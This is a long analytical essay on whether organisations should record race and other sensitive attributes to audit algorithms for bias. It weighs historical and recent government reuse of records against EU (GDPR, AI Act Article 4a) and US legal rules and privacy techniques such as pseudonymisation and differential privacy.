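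The study weakens the claim that someone must hold the attribute, at least if "someone" means the organisation under examination. The IRS still has no race column, and researchers found the gap anyway. But their method depended on race data that others had recorded, linked to first names in mortgage applications, to surnames and neighbourhoods in the census, and to individuals in the voter records. It also left a wide range, from 2.9 to 4.7, and required names and addresses from the whole country's tax returns, which can themselves be used to harm people. The study still supports a weaker claim, that somebody must hold the attribute for enough people to check the estimates.

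### Old records under new governments

Critics of recording worry that official categories make race look natural. They also argue that records outlive their original purpose, that governments and companies can put them to other uses, that consent can't cover uses nobody has thought of yet, and that measuring a gap doesn't necessarily lead anyone to close it.

The best-known evidence about the reuse of sensitive records comes from the Netherlands. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept registers of all residents that recorded their religion. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register separately. About 160,000 people did so, including some with only one or two Jewish grandparents. Refusing was dangerous because officials could check the older records. Around three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared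 with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry but destroyed only a fraction of the cards.

Historians also point to other causes, such as the kind of occupation government the Germans installed, the cooperation of Dutch officials and police, and the lack of places to hide in a flat and crowded country. Nobody knows how many people would have survived without the registers. But the registers clearly made it easier to find and deport Jews, and the clerks who filled them in had no reason to foresee that use.

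The 1940 United States census recorded race. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans, in some cities by block, and the army used them to plan the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast to camps. In March 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census answers. In 2007 the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson published evidence that the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943.

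The block counts named nobody, but the army used them to work out where to go. Publishing totals protects individuals from a curious neighbour much better than it protects a group from its government.

### Tax and Medicaid records since 2025

The current US administration has used tax and health records to find people to deport. In July 2025, under an agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the IRS began processing requests for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, reports that the IRS handed over 47,289 records before a judge stopped it. The law lets the IRS share an address only if the requesting agency already supplies one, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code.

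On September 8, 2026, three federal appeals judges unanimously upheld a preliminary injunction against the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing agreement (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The injunction dates from November 2025 and blocks the agreement while the lawsuit continues. The judges concluded that the agreement probably breaks the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

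The dispute over Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, is messier. Oregon Department of Justice's *Improper Sharing of Medicaid Data with ICE* gives a timeline of the lawsuit, which a group of states filed in July 2025. The main events so far are these:

- August 2025: Judge Vince Chhabria barred health officials from sharing the states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement.
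- December 2025: he allowed them to share "basic biographical, location, and contact information", as Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data* quotes the order. This covered only immigrants without lawful status.
- January 2026: officials sent ICE far more, including one file on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.
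- April and May 2026: the government agreed to stop using the data for the time being, and the judge then paused the sharing.
- July 2026: the government admitted that it had sent ICE the file on millions of people again, by mistake.

NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports that ICE had passed the January file to Palantir, a data analysis company that runs an app showing agents the addresses of people they may deport. Palantir said it had purged the file. ICE deleted its own copy after the second transfer, but a day later found that half a dozen users still had the January file. An ICE official told the court that the agency had trouble confirming it had found every copy.

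The judge has since ordered 22 states and the government to agree on what his injunction covers, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. He was unsure how the injunction applied to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation. As of late 2026, the tax agreement is on hold and the limits on Medicaid data are unsettled.

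Both cases are strong evidence that governments reuse records, and that court orders come after some of the data has been shared. They also complicate the argument against race columns. ICE wanted addresses and, in the Medicaid case, immigration status, so deleting race from either file would have protected nobody. A privacy officer should therefore worry first about columns that show where a person can be found, and then about any column that identifies the people a government is looking for, as race did in 1942.

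The legal limits did give some protection. Congress restricted the sharing of tax records after the Watergate scandal in the 1970s, and half a century later judges relied on that law to stop the IRS from sharing them. But the wartime census shows that such a limit gives little protection once the legislature removes it. A hospital can't know whether the limits on its records will last, so patients are safest if it has already deleted their records or never tied them to names.

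Companies also put people's data to new uses. IBM measured the faces in Flickr users' photographs, and Facebook inferred its users' "ethnic affinity". A company can't detain anyone, but Andrus and Villeneuve point out that direct discrimination remains fairly common in hiring, advertising and pricing, because victims find it hard to prove. A company that records an attribute to detect such discrimination also gains the data it would need to practise it.

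### Consent and control by communities

Around 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples to researchers from Arizona State University, believing the research was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The consent forms had referred broadly to studying the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 tribe members and returned the samples.

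A broad consent form permits almost any use, so the people who sign it learn very little about how their data will be used. A narrow form is more honest, but it rules out useful work that nobody had planned. Hospital patients who gave their race at reception ten years ago did not agree to its use in a fairness audit or a deportation list.

Organisations can ask for consent again when they want to use the data in a new way, or set a date for deleting it. Asking again works for Sony's paid participants but is much harder with patients from ten years of emergency care, many of whom have moved or died. Consent is also given by individuals, while some research harms whole groups. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins, which affected members who had never given blood.

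The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a tribe or nation decides what data researchers may collect about its members, who may use the data and for what purpose. It can refuse a study even if every participant has agreed to join, and it can set conditions, such as keeping the data on its own servers.

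Communities that want control over their data may also want more of it recorded. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tribal health organisations in the United States struggled to get data on their own members from federal and state agencies. They wanted more detailed records and wanted to hold those records themselves.

The approach suits groups that have governments. It is harder to apply to Black patients at a city hospital, who have no council to speak for them, or to a Native patient who lives far from her tribe and has never enrolled in it. A hospital could appoint a panel of patients, but the hospital would then be choosing who speaks for the group. Panels can also decide by majority, which leaves a frightened minority within the group no better protected than before. Even with these problems, a panel with the power to refuse is better than a privacy notice that patients rarely read.

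### Measuring without repairing

The tax study also shows how an agency can respond once someone measures a gap. In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) acknowledged that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. Audits of EITC claimants fell by 53% from fiscal year 2023 to 2024, according to Fox Rothschild's *IRS increased audits of high income individuals during FY2024* (2025). The agency introduced a new scoring model and planned to test two others.

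*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found, however, that the IRS hadn't set any measurable goal for reducing the racial gap in audits. The IRS planned to estimate the race of the people it audited only after the audits were complete, and hadn't decided how to use the estimates. The agency agreed to define measures and check the figures every year.

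Fewer audits of claimants should narrow the gap between Black taxpayers and everyone else, since most of that gap came from such audits, but they won't necessarily make selection among claimants fairer. The inspectors also describe a cause that is easier to fix. The IRS's data often lacked parents' social security numbers, most often for Black and Hispanic fathers, so it couldn't confirm that a child qualified. The IRS filled in many of the missing numbers with help from the Social Security Administration, though more for mothers than for fathers.

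The critics are right that measurement doesn't repair anything by itself. That is a weak reason not to measure, since it is hard to see why the IRS would have changed anything without the study, but it does make it important to ask what will happen afterwards before collecting the data. The transplant network's race records led to a repair because a rule required hospitals to credit Black patients with lost waiting time.

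An organisation may also prefer not to know whether it discriminates, because finding discrimination in its own records without a plan to fix it can help someone sue. Andrus and Villeneuve report that this risk discourages companies from using demographic data even where the law allows it.

### France and the removed US survey questions

France is the usual example of a country that does without racial statistics. Its 1978 data protection law forbids the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use facts such as names, birthplaces and former nationality, but couldn't be based on ethnic origin or race. One reason for France's caution is the card index of Jews that the Paris police compiled during the German occupation.

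French researchers get around much of this. Large official surveys ask where people's parents were born, and the census has included an optional question about it since 2025. In a survey published in 2017, the national rights ombudsman asked more than 5,000 people how others see them. Young men who said others saw them as Black or Arab were about 20 times as likely as everyone else to report police checks. A 2021 study sent about 9,600 invented job applications and found that those with North African names were roughly a third less likely to get a reply.

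France can therefore show that discrimination exists, but it has much more trouble showing where. These studies are occasional and national, and a French hospital has no routine record it could use to check its own triage. Parents' birthplaces also become less useful with each generation, because the grandchildren of immigrants mostly have parents born in France.

The US government stopped recording gender identity more abruptly. An executive order of January 20, 2025, told federal agencies not to ask for it on their forms, on the ground that only biological sex gives a meaningful basis for identification. Agencies then dropped the question from several surveys, including the National Crime Victimization Survey, where it had appeared since 2016. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had used that survey's answers from 2017 and 2018 to calculate that transgender people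 suffered about 86 violent crimes a year per 1,000 people, compared with about 22 for everyone else.

The remaining columns can't replace that question. Surnames and addresses are poor predictors of whether someone is transgender, so the method that worked for taxes fails here. Private surveys of transgender people mostly rely on volunteers, who may differ from those who don't take part, so these surveys can't give a reliable crime rate. France kept several rough substitutes for the classification it dropped, while the US order left almost none.

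Someone could defend the order as protecting transgender people's privacy, though its supporters didn't. Administrative records pose more risk to that privacy than the survey, which publishes only figures without names. In 2022 the Texas attorney general's office asked the state's licensing agency how many drivers had changed the sex on their licences. Removing a question from a crime survey does nothing to protect records like those.

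### What practitioners said

Most companies never settle these arguments and don't have the data. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on fairness in software or knew the policies on demographic data. Of these, 34 came from for-profit technology companies, and 80% worked in the United States. The researchers found them partly through their own contacts and LinkedIn, so the sample isn't representative.

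Almost all of them described getting demographic data as a major obstacle. Nearly every company that collected its own data had its users' age and gender, and often used them to look for bias. Few companies outside hiring, health care and some financial services had data on race, so most didn't try to check for racial bias. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said one who worked in social media.

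European law affected the fairness teams even though most were in the US. Few thought the GDPR completely banned collecting data on race, but companies generally preferred to avoid the risk. The GDPR's principle of collecting no more data than necessary also put the teams at a disadvantage, because they had to prove they needed the data before they had any to prove it with. A check for bias is partly an experiment, so a team can't promise to find anything.

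The interviewees reported that their companies also discouraged guessing people's race instead of asking for it, partly because a user who requests a copy of their data might discover the guess. Outside auditors and companies that sell software to other businesses had the least access to sensitive data. This is odd, because an outside auditor has less reason than the company to overlook a problem.

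The paper dates from early 2021, so rules and habits may have changed since. The interviews suggest that age and gender became the standard checks because companies already had that data. This is consistent with the narrow range of attributes in public research datasets.

### What the hospital's two sides must show

Suppose a hospital's data team wants to keep the race column to check its triage model, and the privacy officer wants to delete it. The data team has to show that the check could detect a problem. If the model misses about 10% of a group's urgent patients, and the team wants to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 140 patients from the group who needed urgent care. If a quarter of the group's patients need urgent care, that means about 550 patients in total. Ten years of visits will easily include that many patients from a large group but may not from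 a very small one, in which case the team needs another reason to record that group's race.

The team must also say beforehand what it will do with the answer. It could write down how large a gap would make the hospital change or withdraw the model, and name the person who can do so. Otherwise, the hospital would be in the same position as the IRS when inspectors found it waiting for an estimate without having decided how to use it.

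The team then has to explain why race must be recorded in the main file. If 2,800 patients answered a separate survey and a fifth belonged to the group, the team would have the 550 it needs. The answers could go to an outside body that links them to the model's results once, reports the error rates and deletes the link. Keeping race in every record has advantages, such as making it possible to catch a problem that develops next year, but the team should have to name them.

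A privacy officer who wants to delete the race column has to show that it adds a danger of its own, because the file already holds names, addresses and diagnoses, and anyone with the names and addresses can estimate race. The column does add a danger if some future holder of the file wants to single people out by race, as the army did in 1942. It adds little if an agency only wants addresses. Deleting race while keeping ten years of addresses removes information that helps with fairness and still leaves the data that ICE asked for.

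The officer must also show how patients would learn about unequal treatment without the column. Saying that the model doesn't use race is not enough, because the tax study showed that such a model can still treat racial groups unequally. A survey or an outside audit would be a fair answer if the hospital pays for it.

On these terms, the data team has the better case for recording race, provided it commits to acting on the result. The privacy officer has the better case against recording immigration status, because very few checks of a triage model need it and, in current cases, a government has used that information to find people through their health insurance.

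## The rules on using sensitive attributes, and the safeguards they require

An organisation with a good reason to record race may still break the law by doing so. The EU generally bans recording it, so the organisation needs an exception. In the US the rules vary by industry and, within banking, by product. A bank must ask mortgage applicants about their race but generally can't ask credit card applicants.

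### The GDPR's ban and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of special category data, such as health data or ethnic origin, but lists ten exceptions. An organisation that relies on one of them also needs a legal ground under Article 6, which covers all personal data. Hospitals use patients' data under the exception for health care. People who build or check datasets mostly rely on explicit consent, research or substantial public interest.

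Explicit consent means that a person clearly states their agreement to a specific use of their data. They must be able to refuse without losing anything, and to withdraw consent later as easily as they gave it. A loan applicant who thinks their answer might affect the decision isn't really free to refuse, so a bank should ask separately, after it has decided on the loan.

The research exception allows scientific or statistical work without consent, but only where EU or national law provides for it and requires safeguards. The rules therefore differ by country. In Germany, the interest in doing the research must substantially outweigh the person's interest in not having their data used. A university study of bias in lending could meet that test, but a bank's routine check of its own model probably wouldn't count as research.

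The exception for substantial public interest also applies only where a law provides for it. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a law that lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to check whether they treat people equally. They may not use the data to make decisions about the individual, and they must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing. The EU has no general law like this, but since July 2026 it has had one for AI.

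### Who may use the data under Article 4a

The AI Act of 2024 originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use special category data to look for bias. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this rule with a new Article 4a, which covers more organisations.

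| Organisation | May it use the data to find and correct bias? | Does the AI Act require it to look for bias in its data? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, such as a company selling credit-scoring software | Yes | Yes, once the high-risk rules start |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as a bank using that software | Yes | No |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | Yes | No |

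In every case, the bias must be likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, under the deal described in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Providers can already use the data, so that they have time to prepare.

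The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) fits this with the GDPR by declaring that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, because it protects people from discrimination. It also says the old rule was too narrow, because deployers can cause bias too, and so can systems outside the high-risk list, such as software that scores applications for public permits and licences.

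The second paragraph of Article 4a, which covers everyone except providers of high-risk systems, expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Such a duty would have had odd results, since a small shop with a chatbot might have had to find out its customers' ethnicity. But a bank that buys its credit model can also choose not to use the permission, and the interviews by Andrus and colleagues suggest that many companies would rather avoid the legal risk. The bank would still be liable for discrimination it hadn't looked for, because EU equality law forbids rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good reason.

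The article lets organisations use the data only as far as "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias, and "strictly" was its most disputed word. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring only that the use be necessary. The EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the stricter test, according to The National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026), and the final deal restored it.

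In a 2023 case about police fingerprint records, the CJEU held that strict necessity requires a particularly rigorous assessment. For example, a bank with two million customers might be able to get a precise enough answer by surveying 62,000 of them. Under an ordinary necessity test, it might argue that asking everyone is simpler and more reliable, but the strict test would require it to explain why the survey isn't enough.

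Article 4a doesn't cover criminal convictions, because it mentions only special categories of data. The AI Act defines these by referring to Article 9 of the GDPR and its equivalents for police and EU bodies, and none of those lists includes convictions. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a company that wants to know whether its hiring software is unfair to people with a criminal record therefore needs a separate law that permits it to use the records. Sex and age aren't special categories either, but testing for bias by sex or age is easier because an ordinary legal ground is enough to use the data.

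Article 4a seems to allow a developer to use group labels while training a corrected model. But an organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so the article is a poor fit for methods that need each new person's group to make a prediction, like the specialised models that Tan and colleagues tested.

### The six conditions

All six conditions apply to every organisation that relies on Article 4a, in addition to the GDPR's own rules.

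| Condition, shortened | Usual way to meet it |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | Try those first and record the result |
| Technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security and privacy measures | Pseudonymisation and a closed computing environment |
| Strict, documented control over who sees the data | Access lists and logs |
| No other party receives or sees the data | Testing in-house |
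| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Automatic deletion dates and destroyed encryption keys |
| Written reasons why the data were strictly necessary | An entry in the record that the GDPR already requires |

Synthetic data are made by software that learns the patterns in a real table, for example that a bank approved 60% of group A and 48% of group B, and generates artificial people who follow the same patterns. Developers can work on the artificial rows while only a few analysts see the real ones. But the software can't learn how ethnicity relates to approval from a table that has no ethnicity column, so somebody has to use real ethnicity data first. When a group has only a few people in the real table, the software may reproduce their records almost exactly, which fails to protect their privacy, or blend them into a larger group, which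 hides the pattern an auditor is looking for.

A list of probable ethnic origins inferred from surnames is very likely special category data itself, given how the CJEU treated partners' names and medicine orders. Inferring ethnicity this way therefore doesn't avoid the first condition.

Pseudonymisation replaces names and customer numbers with codes and stores the link between them separately. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any input into a string of characters that nobody can convert back directly. But a thief can hash every possible customer number and look up the matches. If the numbers have ten digits, there are only 10 billion of them, and one good graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Mixing a secret key into every calculation, and storing the key separately, prevents this. Even then, the other columns can identify someone, as a rare illness did in the invented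 table of five patients.

To limit re-use, the organisation can keep the rows in a closed environment, where analysts send in a question and get back only totals. A log records who asked what, when and why, and someone outside the team should read it. The log doesn't replace the closed environment, because it can't trace a copy that someone has taken away, which was ICE's problem with the Medicaid file.

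Because of the ban on sharing, an organisation relying on Article 4a can't give its ethnicity data to an outside body to check the model, even if that body would report only the error rates. The body would have to collect the data itself, probably with explicit consent. It's also unclear whether a cloud company that hosts the data counts as another party. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" leaves out companies that process data on someone's instructions, but Article 4a uses the phrase "other parties" and doesn't define it.

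Encryption offers a partial way out. Suppose a survey body knows which applicants belong to group B, and a bank knows whom it approved:

1. The survey body writes 1 for each member of B and 0 for everyone else, and encrypts every number with a method that allows addition without decryption.
2. It sends the encrypted list to the bank, which can't read it.
3. The bank adds up the encrypted numbers of the applicants it approved, and sends back the encrypted total.
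4. The survey body decrypts the total, which is the number of B applicants whom the bank approved.

The technique keeps people's ethnicity from the bank and their loan outcomes from the survey body. A cautious lawyer might still treat the encrypted list as transmitted data. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) described techniques like this as promising but not yet widely used for testing bias.

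Deleting the data is difficult because copies remain in backups. An organisation can encrypt the data from the start and destroy the key at the end, which makes every copy unreadable. Nobody can then recheck the result, and a check the following year needs new data. The end of the retention period also triggers deletion, so a team that has found a bias but failed to correct it must still delete the data, though it can keep the error rates.

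The written reasons are the easiest condition to meet and may be the most useful. A team has to explain what it tried before using people's ethnicity and why that failed, which requires it to know what it is looking for.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Totals can also reveal sensitive information about individuals. Suppose a hospital reports that its model missed 12 minority patients who needed urgent care. One patient then withdraws her data, and the hospital next reports 11. Anyone who knows that she withdrew now knows that she needed urgent care and that the model missed her.

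Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to published figures. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record and any set of possible results,

probability of the result with the person ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without the person

and the same holds the other way round. The smaller ε is, the less the figures reveal. With ε = 0.5, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.65. A neighbour who thought the chance that the patient was in the data was 50% could be at most 62% sure after seeing the figure, whatever else the neighbour knew.

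One standard method for counts adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, which is about 2.8 when ε = 0.5. This standard deviation is the same whatever the size of the group, so the relative error is largest for small groups.

| True count | Typical change from the noise |
|---|---|
| 12 | 24% |
| 12,000 | 0.02% |

Noise in the counts can make a fairness check much less precise for a small group. If the model missed 12 of a minority's 30 urgent patients, its false negative rate for that group is 40%, with a margin of about 18 points either way from chance alone. Noise in the 12 widens that margin to about 25 points. For a group of 30,000 urgent patients with the same rate, the noise makes no visible difference.

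Publishing more reports makes the trade-off worse because their ε values add up. Ten reports at 0.5 each give a total of 5, which offers very little protection because it allows a factor of 148 instead of 1.65. To keep the total at 0.5, the hospital would need to add ten times as much noise to each report, which would make a count of 12 meaningless. The US Census Bureau added noise to its 2020 counts, and the National Congress of American Indians warned that this could distort the figures for small tribal areas.

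Article 4a requires state-of-the-art privacy measures but doesn't name differential privacy. Inside a closed environment, giving a few analysts an exact count is probably safe enough. Adding noise to the figures makes more sense when the organisation publishes its results. For very small groups, publishing one exact figure for a longer period may be better than publishing a noisy one every month.

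### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the GDPR, in a separate package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament won't find it easy to agree, as its members have proposed over 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online tracking, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the campaign group noyb. The two institutions then have to negotiate, so the current GDPR still applies.

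Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the parts of the Council's text that matter most for datasets:

- Companies could rely on their "legitimate interest" to use personal data for developing and running AI, without consent. People could object.
- Special category data could be present in training data only incidentally, as a leftover. A company that found any would have to delete them. If that was technically impossible, it would have to keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties.
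- Pseudonymised data wouldn't count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in them.
- Companies would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so, up from 72.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states refused, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The data protection authorities had also opposed the change.

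The exception for leftover sensitive data wouldn't help anyone who wants to check for bias, because it covers data that a company tried to avoid, and a bias check uses the data deliberately. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, makes this distinction explicit and refers companies that need the data for finding bias to the AI Act. It also excludes from the exception any sensitive facts that users type into a chatbot.

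A company that trained a model on web images like those in CommonPool would therefore have to remove captions that link named people to a religion whenever it found them. Removing them would protect the people named, and an auditor would lose very little.

The legitimate-interest rule is the most controversial part. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls it "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the text presumes a company's interest in AI outweighs people's privacy, and that the listed safeguards are already in the GDPR. Cornelißen disagrees and thinks companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, as they do now. The group seems right about the safeguards. Its claim that companies could use all their old data with almost no limits goes too far for special category data, because the ban in Article 9 would remain,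 with only the exception for leftover data added.

Two other changes could affect audits. The Council supports a broader, principle-based definition of scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The May draft adds that research may serve commercial interests, but that a company can't make its work research by calling it research. And if pseudonymised records stopped being personal data for an outside auditor, the auditor would face less legal risk in holding them. They would still be personal data for the bank, though, so Article 4a would probably still ban the bank from sharing them.

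### Who may ask about race in the United States

American law has no general ban like Article 9. It has different rules for different industries, and Bogen and colleagues found that these rules contradict each other.

| Organisation | Rule on recording race |
|---|---|
| Mortgage lenders | Must ask, and must report the answers |
| Most other consumer lenders | May not ask, except to test themselves for discrimination |
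| Private employers with 100 or more staff | Must report the racial makeup of their workforce every year |
| Hospitals and health insurers | Mostly free to ask, and many do so by choice |

Both lending rules come from the mid-1970s. Lenders at the time often made unmarried women find a man to co-sign a loan. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and regulators banned lenders from asking applicants their race because they feared lenders would use the answer to discriminate. A year later Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act because banks were taking deposits from city neighbourhoods and not lending there. That law relied on publishing lending data, and later amendments added applicants' race and sex.

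The Federal Reserve twice considered letting lenders outside the mortgage business ask applicants about race. Supporters pointed out that mortgage lenders had been recording race without the harm regulators feared. The credit industry complained about the cost and warned that the question might put off some minority applicants. In 2003 the Federal Reserve kept the ban because it still thought the data could lead to discrimination, and that voluntary answers would be incomplete and hard to compare between lenders.

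Mortgage lending offers good evidence against the fear that race data will be misused, though weaker evidence that recording race reduces discrimination. Lending to minority and lower-income areas rose significantly after lenders began to report race in 1990, but Bogen and colleagues caution that nobody can tell whether collecting the data caused the rise.

The ban on asking borrowers their race makes it harder to compensate the right people for discrimination. In 2013 federal regulators concluded that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Because the regulators could only estimate who those borrowers were, some of the $80 million in compensation went to white customers.

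The annual reports covered more than 50 million workers by 2017. Staff can state their own race, and if they decline, their employer may judge it from their appearance. Employers are not allowed to use the data to choose whom to hire. Many health insurers used to believe that recording race was illegal, but lawyers concluded that it wasn't. Experts advised insurers to keep estimated race out of patients' medical records and use it only for totals.

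About twenty states have general privacy laws, and most require a company to get consent before it uses sensitive data such as race or health. Maryland's is stricter and lets a company collect such data only if strictly necessary for a product or service the person has requested. A shop that asks about race only to check its software for bias may not meet that standard. Most of these laws exempt banks, or the financial data that federal privacy law already covers, so they affect shops and job websites more. Bogen and colleagues warned that privacy laws could deter companies from honest self-testing, and pointed to a 2019 federal bill, which Congress never passed, that had an explicit exception for it.

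### The retreat from disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their race. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule harms one group more and the organisation can't justify it. Using an algorithm that doesn't use race as an input is rarely disparate treatment, so most legal claims about unfair software rely on disparate impact, and those claims need figures for each group.

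The federal government has largely stopped pursuing such claims:

- In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1965 order that made federal contractors take steps against discrimination and collect data on applicants' race and sex.
- In April 2025 he told agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority.
- In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
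- In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive its funding.

Critics of disparate impact rules argue that the rules push employers and lenders to favour some races so that their figures look equal, which is itself discrimination. That can happen, and an organisation that closes a gap by treating applicants differently by race would be breaking the law. But a company can also respond by choosing a better prediction target, as the makers of the health-cost algorithm did, without using anyone's race in a decision.

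Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. States can act too. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that its model used the average default rate of each applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, and that it hadn't tested the model for such effects. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025.

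The federal retreat affects the recording of sensitive attributes mostly by changing incentives. A company that no longer expects a regulator to ask for group figures has less reason to collect them, and its lawyers may see a racial breakdown mainly as evidence for a lawsuit against it.

### One credit model, tested in the EU and the US

Suppose a bank in the EU and a bank in the US use the same model to decide who gets a credit card, and neither has recorded applicants' ethnicity. At both banks, an ethnic minority makes up 3% of applicants. The model approves 48% of these applicants and 60% of the others, but nobody knows this yet.

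The EU bank built the model itself, so it is a provider, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list. From December 2027 it will therefore have to check the model for bias. EU consumer credit rules that took effect in November 2026 forbid special category data in credit checks, so the bank may not use ethnicity to judge applicants, but Article 4a lets it use ethnicity to test the model for bias. Synthetic data can't help, because the bank has no ethnicity data for software to learn from.

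The bank decides to survey a sample of past applicants after it has ruled on their applications. To estimate the minority's approval rate to within 5 percentage points, it needs answers from about 370 minority applicants. If about a fifth of people reply, it has to write to about 62,000 applicants.

The replies will be skewed because people who got a card are more likely to answer. Suppose 30% of approved applicants reply and 10% of refused ones do. Among those who reply, the bank has approved 73% of the minority and 82% of everyone else, so the gap looks like 8 points instead of 12. The bank knows whom it approved, so it can correct this by counting each refused applicant's answer three times. That restores the true rates, as long as ethnicity doesn't also affect who replies, but it widens the margin of error for the minority to about 6 points. The bank would conclude that the gap is probably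 between 6 and 18 points.

A gap in approvals doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups' incomes and debts may differ. The bank would next check whether minority customers repay more reliably than others with the same score, which would suggest that the model underrates them. It would also look for inputs that lower the minority's scores without helping to predict repayment. It would remove any it found, retrain the model, test it again with the same answers and then delete those answers. An outside consultancy couldn't do this work with the bank's ethnicity data.

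A US bank can run a survey that asks about race, because federal rules allow lenders to do so to test their own compliance. The results are generally privileged, so regulators can't demand them, as long as the bank acts on any likely violation it finds. This protection covers new information such as survey answers, but not statistics the bank calculates from its existing files.

The other option is to estimate race from surnames and addresses. This costs almost nothing and covers every applicant, but the estimates can be badly inaccurate. In the earlier table of three invented lenders, weighting turned a true gap of 46 points into 21. The results are also not privileged. A US bank that expects little scrutiny from federal regulators might reasonably use neither option, though the Massachusetts case shows the risk.

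If the same US bank used the model for mortgages, it would already have most applicants' race on file, so it could quickly calculate the gap without surveying applicants or guessing their race. A journalist could also calculate it, because the government publishes a version of the mortgage data without names.
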